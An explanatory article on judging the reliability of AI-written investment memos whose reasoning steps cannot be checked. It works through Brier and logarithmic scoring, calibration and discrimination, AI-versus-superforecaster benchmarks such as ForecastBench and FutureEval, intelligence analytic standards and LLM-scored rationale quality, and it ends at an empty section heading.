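# Evaluating the reliability of AI-written analyses whose reasoning steps cannot be checked

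## What an unverifiable reasoning chain is, and how forecasts are scored

A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write an investment case or a strategic assessment in a few minutes. The text is usually a reasoning chain, a series of written inferences in which later claims rest on earlier ones, ending in a conclusion such as a recommendation to buy a company's shares. Many of the claims in between are unverifiable steps, which the reader cannot check when using the analysis, such as what a regulator will decide next spring or what a lender has privately agreed to. Evaluating the reliability of such an analysis means finding out how much to trust its conclusion when many of the steps behind it cannot be checked. Intelligence analysts were already writing about this problem in the 1960s, and the standard tools for scoring forecasts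 go back to work on weather prediction in the 1950s.

### Proofs, programs and memos

A mathematical proof is also a reasoning chain, but its reader can have every step checked. Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes how Lean reports whether each step is valid and how checking a finished proof takes little compute. The same holds for a proof that software behaves correctly. This checking has limits. A badly chosen plan for the proof may not cause trouble until many steps later, and the proof shows only that a program meets a formal specification, which may not capture what the programmer wanted.

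*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a position paper, argues that recent gains in LLM reasoning are concentrated in fields with a sound checker that is easy to run: mathematics with known answers, code with tests, and formal proof. It also claims that models trained on human preferences or another model's grades plateau at fluent reasoning that nobody can check. The paper's experiments are deliberately minimal, so this second claim rests more on argument than on measurement. If it is right, a model's results in mathematics are weak evidence about the quality of its investment memos.

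A reader can check parts of a memo, for example by recomputing a ratio or looking up last year's revenue in the annual report. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) call a written chain valid when each step is correct under the rules of its domain and the steps agree with one another and with the conclusion. They want mechanical tests of validity wherever these exist, such as redoing the arithmetic or replaying the log of an AI system's tool use. But no rule of finance settles whether a full order book makes a takeover more likely to pay off. For steps like that, they fall back on grading against a written rubric, and they count the result as weaker evidence.

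### Four kinds of unverifiable step

Sherman Kent, who sat on the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) board that approved national intelligence estimates, distinguished three basic kinds of statement in *Words of Estimative Probability*. He imagined an officer giving a briefing on an aerial photograph. The officer first says that there is a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, which the photograph shows. He then says that it is almost certainly a military airfield. Somebody knows whether it is, but he does not. Finally, he says that the country will probably lengthen the runway, which perhaps nobody can know, because its government may not have decided yet. Kent thought that the most important passages of intelligence writing contain far more statements of the second and third kinds than of the first.

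For an investment or strategy memo it helps to separate four kinds of unverifiable step:

- Future events: "the regulator will clear the merger by June."
- Counterfactuals, or claims about what would have happened otherwise: "without the merger, the target would have lost its largest customer."
- Private facts: "the lenders have no right to withdraw if earnings fall."
- Judgements: "the management team is strong enough to run both businesses."

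Claims about future events can be checked if one waits, and private facts may come out in a filing or a lawsuit. A counterfactual can never be checked directly, because only one of the two histories takes place. In Smithsonian magazine's *Risks and Riddles*, Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the US National Intelligence Council, asks whether the absence of a major terrorist attack would be due to prevention, luck, or a threat that analysts had overstated from the start. Judgements are hard to settle for a different reason, since two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about what is "strong enough".

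The wording of a claim does not always show whether it is a fact that can be looked up or a forecast. The same Smithsonian magazine essay retells the writer Malcolm Gladwell's observation about Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron's reported profits looked like facts that any reader could look up. A year before the scandal broke, several financial analysts worked through the company's published accounts and realised that the profits depended on events that had not yet happened. The profits were therefore forecasts, and actual cash flow was close to nil.

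Automatic fact-checking of LLM text mostly avoids claims that can't be checked. *VERISCORE* (2024), a method for scoring the factuality of long answers, extracts only claims that describe a single event or state and ignores advice and opinion. The grading instructions in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) also exclude subjective claims and loose speculation about the future, but they allow claims of the form "if X, then Y" because a grader can assess their logic and plausibility. By that standard, "if the regulator clears the merger, the financing will hold" counts as verifiable. It isn't verifiable for an investor, since a plausible conditional can still be false. A high factuality score for a memo may therefore reflect the accuracy of its inputs and very little of what the writer inferred from them.

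### An invented memo

Take a hypothetical memo, invented here for illustration. An AI system recommends the shares of a company that has agreed to buy a rival, and it attaches a probability to each of four steps:

1. The regulator clears the merger (0.8).
2. The financing holds, given clearance (0.9).
3. The cost savings reach their target, given completion (0.7).
4. The buyer's shares beat their sector index over 12 months, given the savings (0.6).

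The memo's conclusion is that the shares will beat the index, with a stated confidence of 75%. "Stated confidence" means the probability the system writes down, not one a researcher computes from the model's internals or from repeated samples of its answers.

On their face all four steps are future events. Underneath, the other kinds do much of the work. The 0.9 for financing depends on loan terms that only the parties have seen, and the 0.7 for savings depends on a judgement about management. If costs do fall, crediting the merger for it is a counterfactual claim. The last three steps are also conditional, so if the regulator blocks the deal, nobody ever learns whether 0.9 was a good number. (Whether 75% fits with the four numbers above it depends on how step probabilities combine.)

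The memo's conclusion, at least, is nearly ready to be scored. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tests LLMs on questions from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. Each question is an unambiguous yes-or-no proposition that resolves when its outcome is settled. To meet that standard, the memo's conclusion must specify the index, the start date and whether dividends count.

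The number in the memo also matters. In 1951 a US estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but the head of the State Department's planning staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of his board, who had all approved the wording, what odds they had meant. Their answers ran from 20% to 80%, so the phrase could not have been proved wrong whether or not an attack came.

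### Scoring a single probability

Yang and colleagues show that counting how many forecasts came out right is a bad way to score probabilities. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.6, and Alice forecasts 0.6 while Bob forecasts 1. Both count as predicting "yes", so both are right 60% of the time, although Alice's forecast is perfect and Bob's is badly overconfident.

The Brier score is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Alice's expected score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40. Someone who always states 0.5 scores exactly 0.25.

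The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The proof is short. If a forecaster believes *q* and states *p*, the expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

Only the first term on the right depends on what the forecaster states, and it is zero when *p* = *q*. Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. If the score used the plain distance between *p* and *y* instead of its square, a forecaster who believed the probability was 0.6 would get the best expected score by stating 1, so the score would reward Bob's behaviour.

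The logarithmic score is the other common proper rule. It equals −ln of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. A claim given a probability of 0.8 scores 0.22 if it comes true and 1.61 if it does not. The penalty for false certainty has no upper limit, and it is infinite when an outcome given zero probability occurs. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, compare four solar-flare forecasts, including one from the Korean Space Weather Agency that has an infinite logarithmic score for this reason but beats a rival from Trinity College Dublin on the Brier score. Dimitriadis and colleagues see no obvious reason to prefer one strictly proper rule to another in general, so choosing one involves judging how bad false certainty is.

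The invented memo's 75% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.0625 if the shares beat the index and 0.5625 if they don't. We can't learn much from either score, because even a forecaster who is right to state 75% will get 0.5625 one time in four. A more informative evaluation needs a set of forecasts.

### Calibration and discrimination

Two separate virtues make a set of forecasts good. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies: of the claims given 70%, about 70% come true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the claims that come true than to those that do not. (Statisticians often call it "resolution", which has nothing to do with a question resolving.)

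If a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.8 to ten claims and six come true, the forecaster is overconfident at 0.8. If the same forecaster assigns 0.3 to ten other claims and three come true, the forecaster is calibrated at 0.3.

The Brier score is the average squared error across the twenty claims. Of the ten claims forecast at 0.8, the six true ones add 0.04 each and the four false ones add 0.64 each, for a total of 2.80. Of the ten forecast at 0.3, the three true ones add 0.49 each and the seven false ones add 0.09 each, for a total of 2.10. The sum is 4.90, which divided by twenty gives a Brier score of 0.245.

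In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split that number into three parts. His method groups the claims by stated probability and uses the base rate, which is the overall share of claims that came true. Here the base rate is 9 out of 20, or 0.45.

| Part | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Gap between stated probability and frequency in each group | ½(0.8 − 0.6)² + ½(0.3 − 0.3)² | 0.020 |
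| Discrimination | Distance of each group's frequency from the base rate | ½(0.6 − 0.45)² + ½(0.3 − 0.45)² | 0.0225 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | How unpredictable the claims are as a set | 0.45 × 0.55 | 0.2475 |

The Brier score is the first minus the second plus the third: 0.020 − 0.0225 + 0.2475 = 0.245.

Another forecaster states 0.45 for each of the twenty claims. Exactly 45% of the claims come true, so miscalibration is zero. Discrimination is also zero, and the score is 0.2475. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that such a constant forecast is perfectly calibrated but gives the user no information about which predictions are more likely to be correct. An investor choosing among twenty mergers would get the same number for each.

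This constant forecast is still the right thing to beat. By the test in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013), a forecast is useful only if its discrimination term exceeds its miscalibration term. The forecaster in the example passes, by 0.0025. Under the logarithmic score the same forecaster fails: 0.694, against 0.688 for always stating the base rate, because the four misses at 0.8 weigh more heavily there. (The comparison is a little harsh, since nobody knew in advance that the base rate would be 0.45.)

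Miscalibration is also easier to fix than poor discrimination. Relabelling every overconfident 0.8 as 0.6 would have removed the miscalibration and lowered the Brier score to 0.225. Relabelling cannot increase discrimination if the claims stay in the same two groups.

Researchers who work on LLMs often report the two qualities with separate measures. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups forecasts into bins by stated probability and averages the gap between mean confidence and the share that came true in each bin, weighted by the number of forecasts in the bin. In the example the gaps are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.10. The always-0.45 forecaster has an ECE of zero, so a low ECE alone doesn't show that a forecaster can tell true claims from false ones. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, a weakness that Dimitriadis and colleagues stress. If five of the ten claims at 0.3 had come true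 instead of three, two bins would give an ECE of 0.2, but a single bin holding all twenty claims would give zero, because the overconfidence in one group would cancel the underconfidence in the other.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures only discrimination. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect prediction drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets won, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The twenty-claim forecaster gets about 0.65, counting ties as half a win, and would get the same after the relabelling from 0.8 to 0.6, because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels.

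In real forecasts, better calibration does not always come with better discrimination. Dimitriadis and colleagues find that, of the four solar-flare forecasts, the Korean one is well calibrated but has the poorest discrimination, while the one from Dublin discriminates better but has the worst calibration.

The third term in the table, base-rate uncertainty, depends only on the questions. If 5% of a set of claims come true, a forecaster who always states 5% earns a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks excellent but takes no skill. Yang and colleagues warn that timing also matters, because the same event may be very uncertain a week ahead and almost settled a few hours before it resolves. They therefore compare each model's score with that of the market price at the same moment. Without such a baseline, a Brier score for an AI system's investment calls is almost impossible to interpret.

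All these measures need known outcomes, and an evaluator can apply them to single steps or to conclusions. Lin and colleagues show that good calibration on the steps does not guarantee good calibration for the analysis as a whole. There are three main positions on what an evaluator should look at when most of a memo's steps are unverifiable. The first is to score the conclusions against outcomes, regardless of the text in between. The second, which Nwadike and colleagues defend for AI reasoning in general, is to judge the written steps themselves, because a bad process can produce a correct answer. The third is to use measures that need no known outcome, such as a check for contradictions. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a forecaster who gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election has made a mistake that an evaluator can see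 before anyone votes.

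## The case for scoring conclusions against outcomes

The Brier score uses only a probability and an outcome, so an evaluator can apply it to a weather model, a committee of economists or an LLM whose reasoning nobody can follow. This is the main argument for ignoring the reasoning steps. Suppose an AI system has assigned a 75% probability to each of a few hundred takeover predictions, and about three-quarters of them came true. An investor then has a reason to take its next 75% seriously, even if nobody has checked its analysis of the loan terms. If only half had come true, a persuasive analysis would not make up for that record.

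The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues built a research tradition on this idea long before LLMs could forecast. They ran tournaments in which people gave probabilities for future events, ranked the entrants by score, and called the best ones superforecasters. According to the Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. The researchers could measure this without knowing how the superforecasters reasoned. On this view, AI systems raise no new problem in principle, because people's reasoning is also opaque and their explanations of their own forecasts may be wrong.

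### Turning the memo into questions

Take the invented merger memo again. To score it, an evaluator first picks out the claims whose outcomes somebody could observe and writes a question for each. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives its AI forecasters a title, some background, the criteria that determine the outcome, and fine print for awkward cases. In short form, the memo might become:

| Claim in the memo | Question | Probability |
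|---|---|---|
| The regulator clears the merger | Will the regulator publish a decision allowing the merger, with or without conditions, by 30 June? | 0.8 |
| The financing holds | If so, will the buyer announce completion by 31 December? | 0.9 |
| The cost savings reach their target | If the merger completes, will the buyer's first full-year accounts afterwards report savings at or above the announced target? | 0.7 |
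| The shares beat the index, given the savings | If the savings reach the target, will the buyer's shares beat the named sector index, dividends included, over the 12 months from the memo's date? | 0.6 |
| Conclusion | Will the shares beat that index over those 12 months? | 0.75 |

The conversion leaves out the judgement that management is strong enough and the claim that the merger caused the savings. The company also reports the savings itself, and it has a strong incentive to report that it hit the target.

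Writing the criteria also reveals a confusion in the memo that a reader could easily miss. The first full-year accounts after completion will probably appear more than 12 months after the memo, so the fourth step makes the share price depend on savings that nobody can confirm until the 12 months are over.

If the regulator blocks the deal, the three questions that begin with "if" are void. One way to avoid this is to ask whether the merger completes by 31 December, which resolves whether or not the deal is blocked. The memo's implied probability of completion by then is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

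Next the evaluator records and dates the probabilities before anyone knows an outcome, and commits to scoring all of them. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, does something close to this in public in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). The page lists probabilities from experts, Metaculus users and three AI forecasting companies (Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch), next to the companies' AI-written rationales and the status of each question. Anyone can score the probabilities without reading the rationales.

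A score then needs to be compared with the scores of other forecasts. For the completion question, suppose that nine in ten comparable deals complete and that a panel of human forecasters puts the probability at 85%. The target's share price also implies a probability. If the offer is $50 a share, and the shares trade at $45 but would fall to $30 without the deal, the implied probability is about (45 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.75, ignoring interest and any reward for bearing risk. All these figures are invented.

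| Forecaster | Probability of completion | Brier score if it completes | Brier score if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo | 0.72 | 0.078 | 0.518 |
| Market price | 0.75 | 0.063 | 0.563 |
| Human panel | 0.85 | 0.023 | 0.723 |
| Base rate | 0.90 | 0.010 | 0.810 |

The memo's forecast scores worst of the four if the merger completes and best if it fails, so one merger isn't enough to rank them. Over many mergers like this one, the forecast closest to the true completion rate scores best. The memo's 0.72 scores better than the market's 0.75 only if such mergers complete less than 73.5% of the time. Likewise, a 75% forecast that the shares will beat the index scores better than a 50% forecast only if such calls come true more than 62.5% of the time.

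Simple baselines can be hard to beat. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes a 2010 study in which the errors of prediction markets were only 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for sports results, and 6% smaller for film box-office receipts. The essay argues that such small percentages can hide a real gain in skill, since sports leagues try to keep results uncertain. Still, if an AI system can't beat the base rate or the market price, its probabilities add nothing to what an investor could have looked up.

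### ForecastBench and the parity claim

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported on an ongoing tournament that applies this procedure to AI systems. Half of ForecastBench's questions are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as Yahoo Finance and FRED, a database of economic statistics. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways, because they often call for judgement about one-off events. Dataset questions reward looking up a lot of data, which suits LLMs.

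The human forecasts in the comparison are older. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's data, counts 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on 21 July 2024. They still had a clear lead in October 2025, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's research. The institute's trend line then projected parity in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

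By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. If the top system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap as big as the observed one 41% of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before.

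Failing to find a difference between the AI systems and the superforecasters is weaker than showing there is none, and the Forecasting Research Institute writes only that parity is "likely". It also warns that the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that gets less reliable with time. The extrapolation is needed because the two groups never answered the same questions, so the benchmark has to adjust for how hard each set of questions was.

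An AI's conclusions can be scored against outcomes even when its reasoning cannot be checked. Cassi's system, for example, writes sub-questions, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another LLM analyse their reasoning before it gives a final forecast. ForecastBench scores only the final forecast, so it does not need to check the earlier steps.

### FutureEval and the Metaculus Cup

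In FutureEval, Metaculus's tournament series, ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer a subset of the questions given to AI systems ("bots"), which cannot see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus pools the forecasts of the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer, pools the ten Pros' forecasts in the same way, and compares the two teams.

Metaculus bases its points on the logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, a one-point lead means that one team gave the actual outcome roughly 1% more probability, in relative terms, than the other team did. Negative numbers in the table mean the Pros were ahead.

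| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

In the table's four seasons from 2024 and 2025, the Pros clearly won three, and the bots showed no steady improvement. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the Pros led by 0.26 points per question that season, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally accurate, a gap at least this large would appear in more than nine seasons out of ten. The Summer interval in the table, which follows from that p-value and the size of the lead, is wide enough that either team could really be six points better, so the result doesn't establish that either team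 is better or that they are tied.

Single bots still do worse than single Pros, though by less than before. Nine of the ten Pros beat every individual bot in Spring, but only four did in Summer. Adding weaker bots to the team also lowers its score, and a pool of all 274 Summer bots trailed the Pros by 12.08 points. The near-tie therefore holds only for a small group of the best bots, and a bot picked at random would do much worse.

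It also came sooner than Metaculus's own projection might have suggested. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that individual AI models answering a standard prompt could pass the Pros by mid-2027, though reaching parity that way is harder than pooling ten specialised bots.

The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest that lasts about four months and draws hundreds of human entrants as well as AI systems. AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Summer 2026 Cup, which ended on 5 September. The Hindustan Times reports that this was the first win for an AI, but that the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such results "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head competition. That seems right. The Cup shows that good AI forecasters can outscore most people who enter, but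 FutureEval is better evidence on whether they match the best human forecasters.

### Is the human baseline fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputed the parity claim within weeks. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with forecasts people made in 2024. Those people also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams beat individuals.

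The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that the baseline is old and plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. Until then, FutureEval provides a better comparison because its Pros make new forecasts each season. Good Judgment said those Pros had beaten AI systems "by a large margin" in every quarterly competition, which was a fair summary of 2024 and 2025 but doesn't fit either 2026 season.

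The point about teamwork is stronger. Taking the median of ten Pros' forecasts is not the same as letting ten people argue for a week. But the comparison can also be unfair to the LLM. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update on the benchmark, objected that it compared a single LLM with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. A crowd's median usually beats its typical member, so this gives the humans an advantage unrelated to individual skill.

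Good Judgment's complaint about the questions matters more for investment memos. The company points out that one of ForecastBench's market questions was whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment's own clients bring it new geopolitical situations and risks for which data are sparse. A strategic assessment usually deals with questions more like those clients' questions.

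### Are the systems just copying the market?

For each market question, ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. A system could do well by repeating that price. Good Judgment says that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given.

Dominus calculated how a forecaster that only copied the market price would score on the benchmark's index, where higher is better and always answering 50% scores 50. In August 2026 it would have scored 70.9 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. ForecastBench's own baseline models typically scored 68.1 when given the market price, so they would have done better to copy it. Without the price they scored 51.5.

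Dominus then tested 527 entries against the market. Of these, 442 were significantly worse, and none was significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Each would be significantly better if tested alone (p = 0.004 and 0.017), and those uncorrected figures deserve some weight because other people had singled out both entries before the analysis.

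The test was harsher than Dominus's summary suggests. It used the price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt and more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 did no better than copying the price in the prompt. About a quarter did at least slightly better, although this count doesn't account for luck.

The copying objection has some decent replies. The superforecasters also saw the price, and one of them wrote that it looked about right. A forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying, since a good independent forecaster will often end up near an accurate price. Some AI forecasters also bet against markets with real money. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with prices on Kalshi, a prediction market. But a few months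 of one company's trading is weak evidence, and newspapers are less likely to report on traders who lose money.

A *Financial Times* test provides evidence in the other direction. According to Good Judgment, the newspaper compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system matched the market but did not beat it, and its rationales listed market trackers among its main inputs. The test was a backtest, and Good Judgment sells superforecasts, but the result fits the pattern in Dominus's data.

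This matters most for claims that have no market price. Investors can infer the odds of a merger completing from the target company's share price, but no market prices the chance that the merger will deliver its planned cost savings. The baseline models' fall from 68.1 to 51.5 shows how badly a system can do without a market price. Those models had no news search either, so the fall is weak evidence of how Cassi's system would perform. A test for memo writing should therefore include many questions without a market, or hide the price where there is one.

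### From short questions to a long memo

A good tournament record is most informative about the memo's first step, which asks whether the regulator will clear the merger by 30 June. That question resembles typical FutureEval questions from Spring 2026, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter or whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by a certain date. If the system that wrote the memo has done well on hundreds of these, its estimate of 0.8 deserves weight even if nobody can follow how the system reached it.

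That holds only if it is the same system. The leading forecasters are pipelines that combine several models with searches, so their record doesn't show how reliable a memo from a general chatbot is. Metaculus runs its own simple bots, each with one model, one prompt and a news service, and none reached the top ten in Spring 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised forecasters.

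The record also covers an easier mix of questions than a memo does. Half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so their outcomes were nearly settled. The Metaculus Cup's four-month season is also shorter than the 12 months in the memo's conclusion. Competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test them properly over several years.

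Alexander, reporting conversations with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, writes that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The researchers thought the systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters, and they were working on a new benchmark. Three of the memo's four steps are conditional, so a system could score very well on ordinary questions and still give poor numbers for the financing, the savings and the shares.

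An investor may misread even an accurate conditional probability. A strong economy could help the buyer hit its savings target and also lift its shares relative to the index. The shares might then beat the index in 60% of the cases where the savings arrive, even though the savings contributed nothing. It is hard to tell from real-world outcomes whether the savings or the economy lifted the shares. The institute's researchers are trying to solve this problem with Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. It is not yet known whether skill at forecasting Freeciv carries over to mergers.

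Tournament organisers also choose the questions, whereas a memo's writer has to decide what is worth asking. A system could give excellent probabilities for the four listed steps while overlooking a rival bidder who forces the buyer to overpay, and a tournament score would not reveal that weakness. Those who favour scoring outcomes have a good answer, which is to score the memos' own conclusions. If a system keeps missing rival bidders, the conclusions it rates 75% likely will come true less than 75% of the time, and people can notice this without identifying what the memos left out. But this requires many resolved memos, and each takes a year to resolve.

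An investor could use a long record of that kind to judge how much to trust the 75%, but it would help less with deciding what to do next. *Telling the Future* argues that decision makers also need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it more or less likely. If the regulator asks for more documents in March, the investor has to decide whether 75% is still right, and the system's past scores contain no information about that request.

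## The case for judging the written reasoning

When the regulator asks for more documents in March, the investor can check the memo for the reasoning behind its 0.8 probability of clearance. If the stated reason was that the two companies sell in different regions, and the request concerns a region where they overlap, the estimate is no longer supported. If the reason was the regulator's long record of approving similar deals, a routine request changes little.

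Timing is another reason to read the argument. The investor has to buy or pass this week, but it will take 12 months to find out whether the memo's conclusion is right. A track record could help, but a newly released model has none.

One outcome is also weak evidence of whether a particular argument is sound. Suppose a system writes many memos that each give a company's shares a 75% chance of beating the index. Half the memos are sound, and their predictions come true 75% of the time. The other half are worthless, and theirs come true 50% of the time. An investor picks one memo at random and waits a year. The chance that the memo was sound rises from 50% to 60% if the shares beat the index and falls to 33% if they don't. A reader can learn more in an afternoon by noticing that the memo counts the same cost savings twice.

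All this assumes that readers can tell good arguments from bad ones, and that better arguments tend to have better conclusions. Researchers have tested both assumptions.

### The intelligence community's standards

US intelligence agencies have a policy of grading written analysis. Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring standards for analysis, after the September 11 attacks and the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which critics saw as intelligence failures. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, set out the standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203. The 2015 version, *Analytic Standards*, is still the basis for this work, and the director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to the official page *IC Analytic Standards*.

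The directive sets nine standards of "tradecraft". Under six of them, analysts should describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgements, consider alternatives, argue clearly and logically, and explain any change from earlier analysis. The other three concern relevance to the reader, accuracy, and the use of charts and maps. The directive also addresses the problem Kent had with "serious possibility" by fixing what such phrases mean. "Likely", for example, means a 55–80% chance.

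These standards would improve the merger memo. Under the directive, the memo should state its assumption about the unseen loan terms, explain what happens to the conclusion if that assumption is wrong, and name signs that would change the judgement, such as a lender trying to sell its share of the loan. On the day the memo arrives, an investor can check whether it does these things.

Each agency must regularly evaluate its products against the standards. In *Better Together*, Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019) tested whether evaluators agree. Fifteen people with postgraduate training in the humanities graded 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems, using a lightly edited version of the official rating scale. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if all the raters give each report the same grade. It was 0.37 for a single rater, which is poor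 by convention and means that nearly two-thirds of the variation in single grades came from something other than differences between the reports. The correlation rose to 0.61 for the average of three raters and 0.90 for the average of all fifteen.

The raters also complained about "box-ticking". One felt that the scale rewarded "just putting headings and separating information", and another that a report could score very well without answering the question. Even for the criterion called "makes accurate judgments", raters recorded whether a report's judgements were unclear, conditioned or unconditioned, not whether they were accurate. Marcoci and colleagues left it to later research to test whether reports with high grades reach correct conclusions.

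### Sixty markers, checked against outcomes

In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, including Tetlock, (2026) tested that link on human forecasts. Most of the data come from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that US intelligence sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The researchers took each forecaster's first rationale on each yes-or-no question and dropped those under ten words, which left 55,463 rationales on 368 questions.

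They then defined sixty reasoning patterns, which they call Explanation Quality Markers, and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. For instance, they expected "Statistical Reasoning", which means using past cases or data such as a base rate, to go with better forecasts. They expected worse forecasts with "Simplification Bias", which means reducing a complex situation to a simplistic view. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to score each rationale on every marker, giving it the question and the forecaster's probability as well. A score of 0 meant no evidence of the marker, 1 meant some or mixed evidence, and 2 meant clear evidence. Scoring the whole set cost about $400.

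The researchers turned the sixty scores into one composite score in four steps:

1. They dropped ten markers that had the same score on at least 99% of rationales.
2. They split the questions into five groups and set one group aside.
3. On the other four groups, they fitted a LASSO regression. This predicts accuracy from a weighted sum of marker scores and penalises large weights, so markers that add little get a weight of zero.
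4. They used those weights to score the rationales in the group they had set aside, then repeated the process for each group.

The composite therefore predicts accuracy on each question using a model fitted without that question's outcome. For single forecasts, 19 markers kept a weight. The largest positive weight went to agreement between the rationale's wording and the forecast probability, so a rationale that calls an event improbable loses credit if the forecast is 70%. The largest negative weight went to expressions of near-certainty, followed by signs of confirmation bias.

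Karvetski and colleagues measured a forecast's accuracy by comparing its Brier score with that of the median of the preceding 11 forecasts on the same question. They averaged each forecaster's accuracy over a season and included only people with at least ten usable rationales. They compared the composite with one built the same way from older text-analysis tools, which count words in categories such as emotion and time or detect signs of complex reasoning.

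| Predictor and data | Correlation with accuracy of single forecasts | Correlation with accuracy of forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Markers, full tournament | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older text analysis, full tournament | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| Markers, rationales that people had rated | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Human ratings, same rationales | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Markers, 2025 transfer test | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Human ratings, 2025 transfer test | 0.19 | 0.33 |

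The first two rows give the main result. The researchers had registered this comparison in advance, which makes it more convincing than a pattern found by searching the data. Of the 36 individual markers with a clear link to forecasters' accuracy, 34 were linked in the direction the researchers had predicted. One exception was complaining that a situation is too complex to forecast, which went with slightly better accuracy.

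GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, so they may have included the outcomes of the tournament's questions. The transfer test addresses this by applying the tournament weights, unchanged, to 42,809 rationales from another study, whose questions resolved in summer 2025, too late for the answers to be in the training data. The researchers made small edits to five marker definitions because people in that study forecast ranges of values instead of probabilities. The correlations fell only slightly, to 0.16 and 0.46, but the new study had just 24 questions, so a few surprising outcomes could have moved these figures a lot.

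### What a correlation of 0.19 says about one memo

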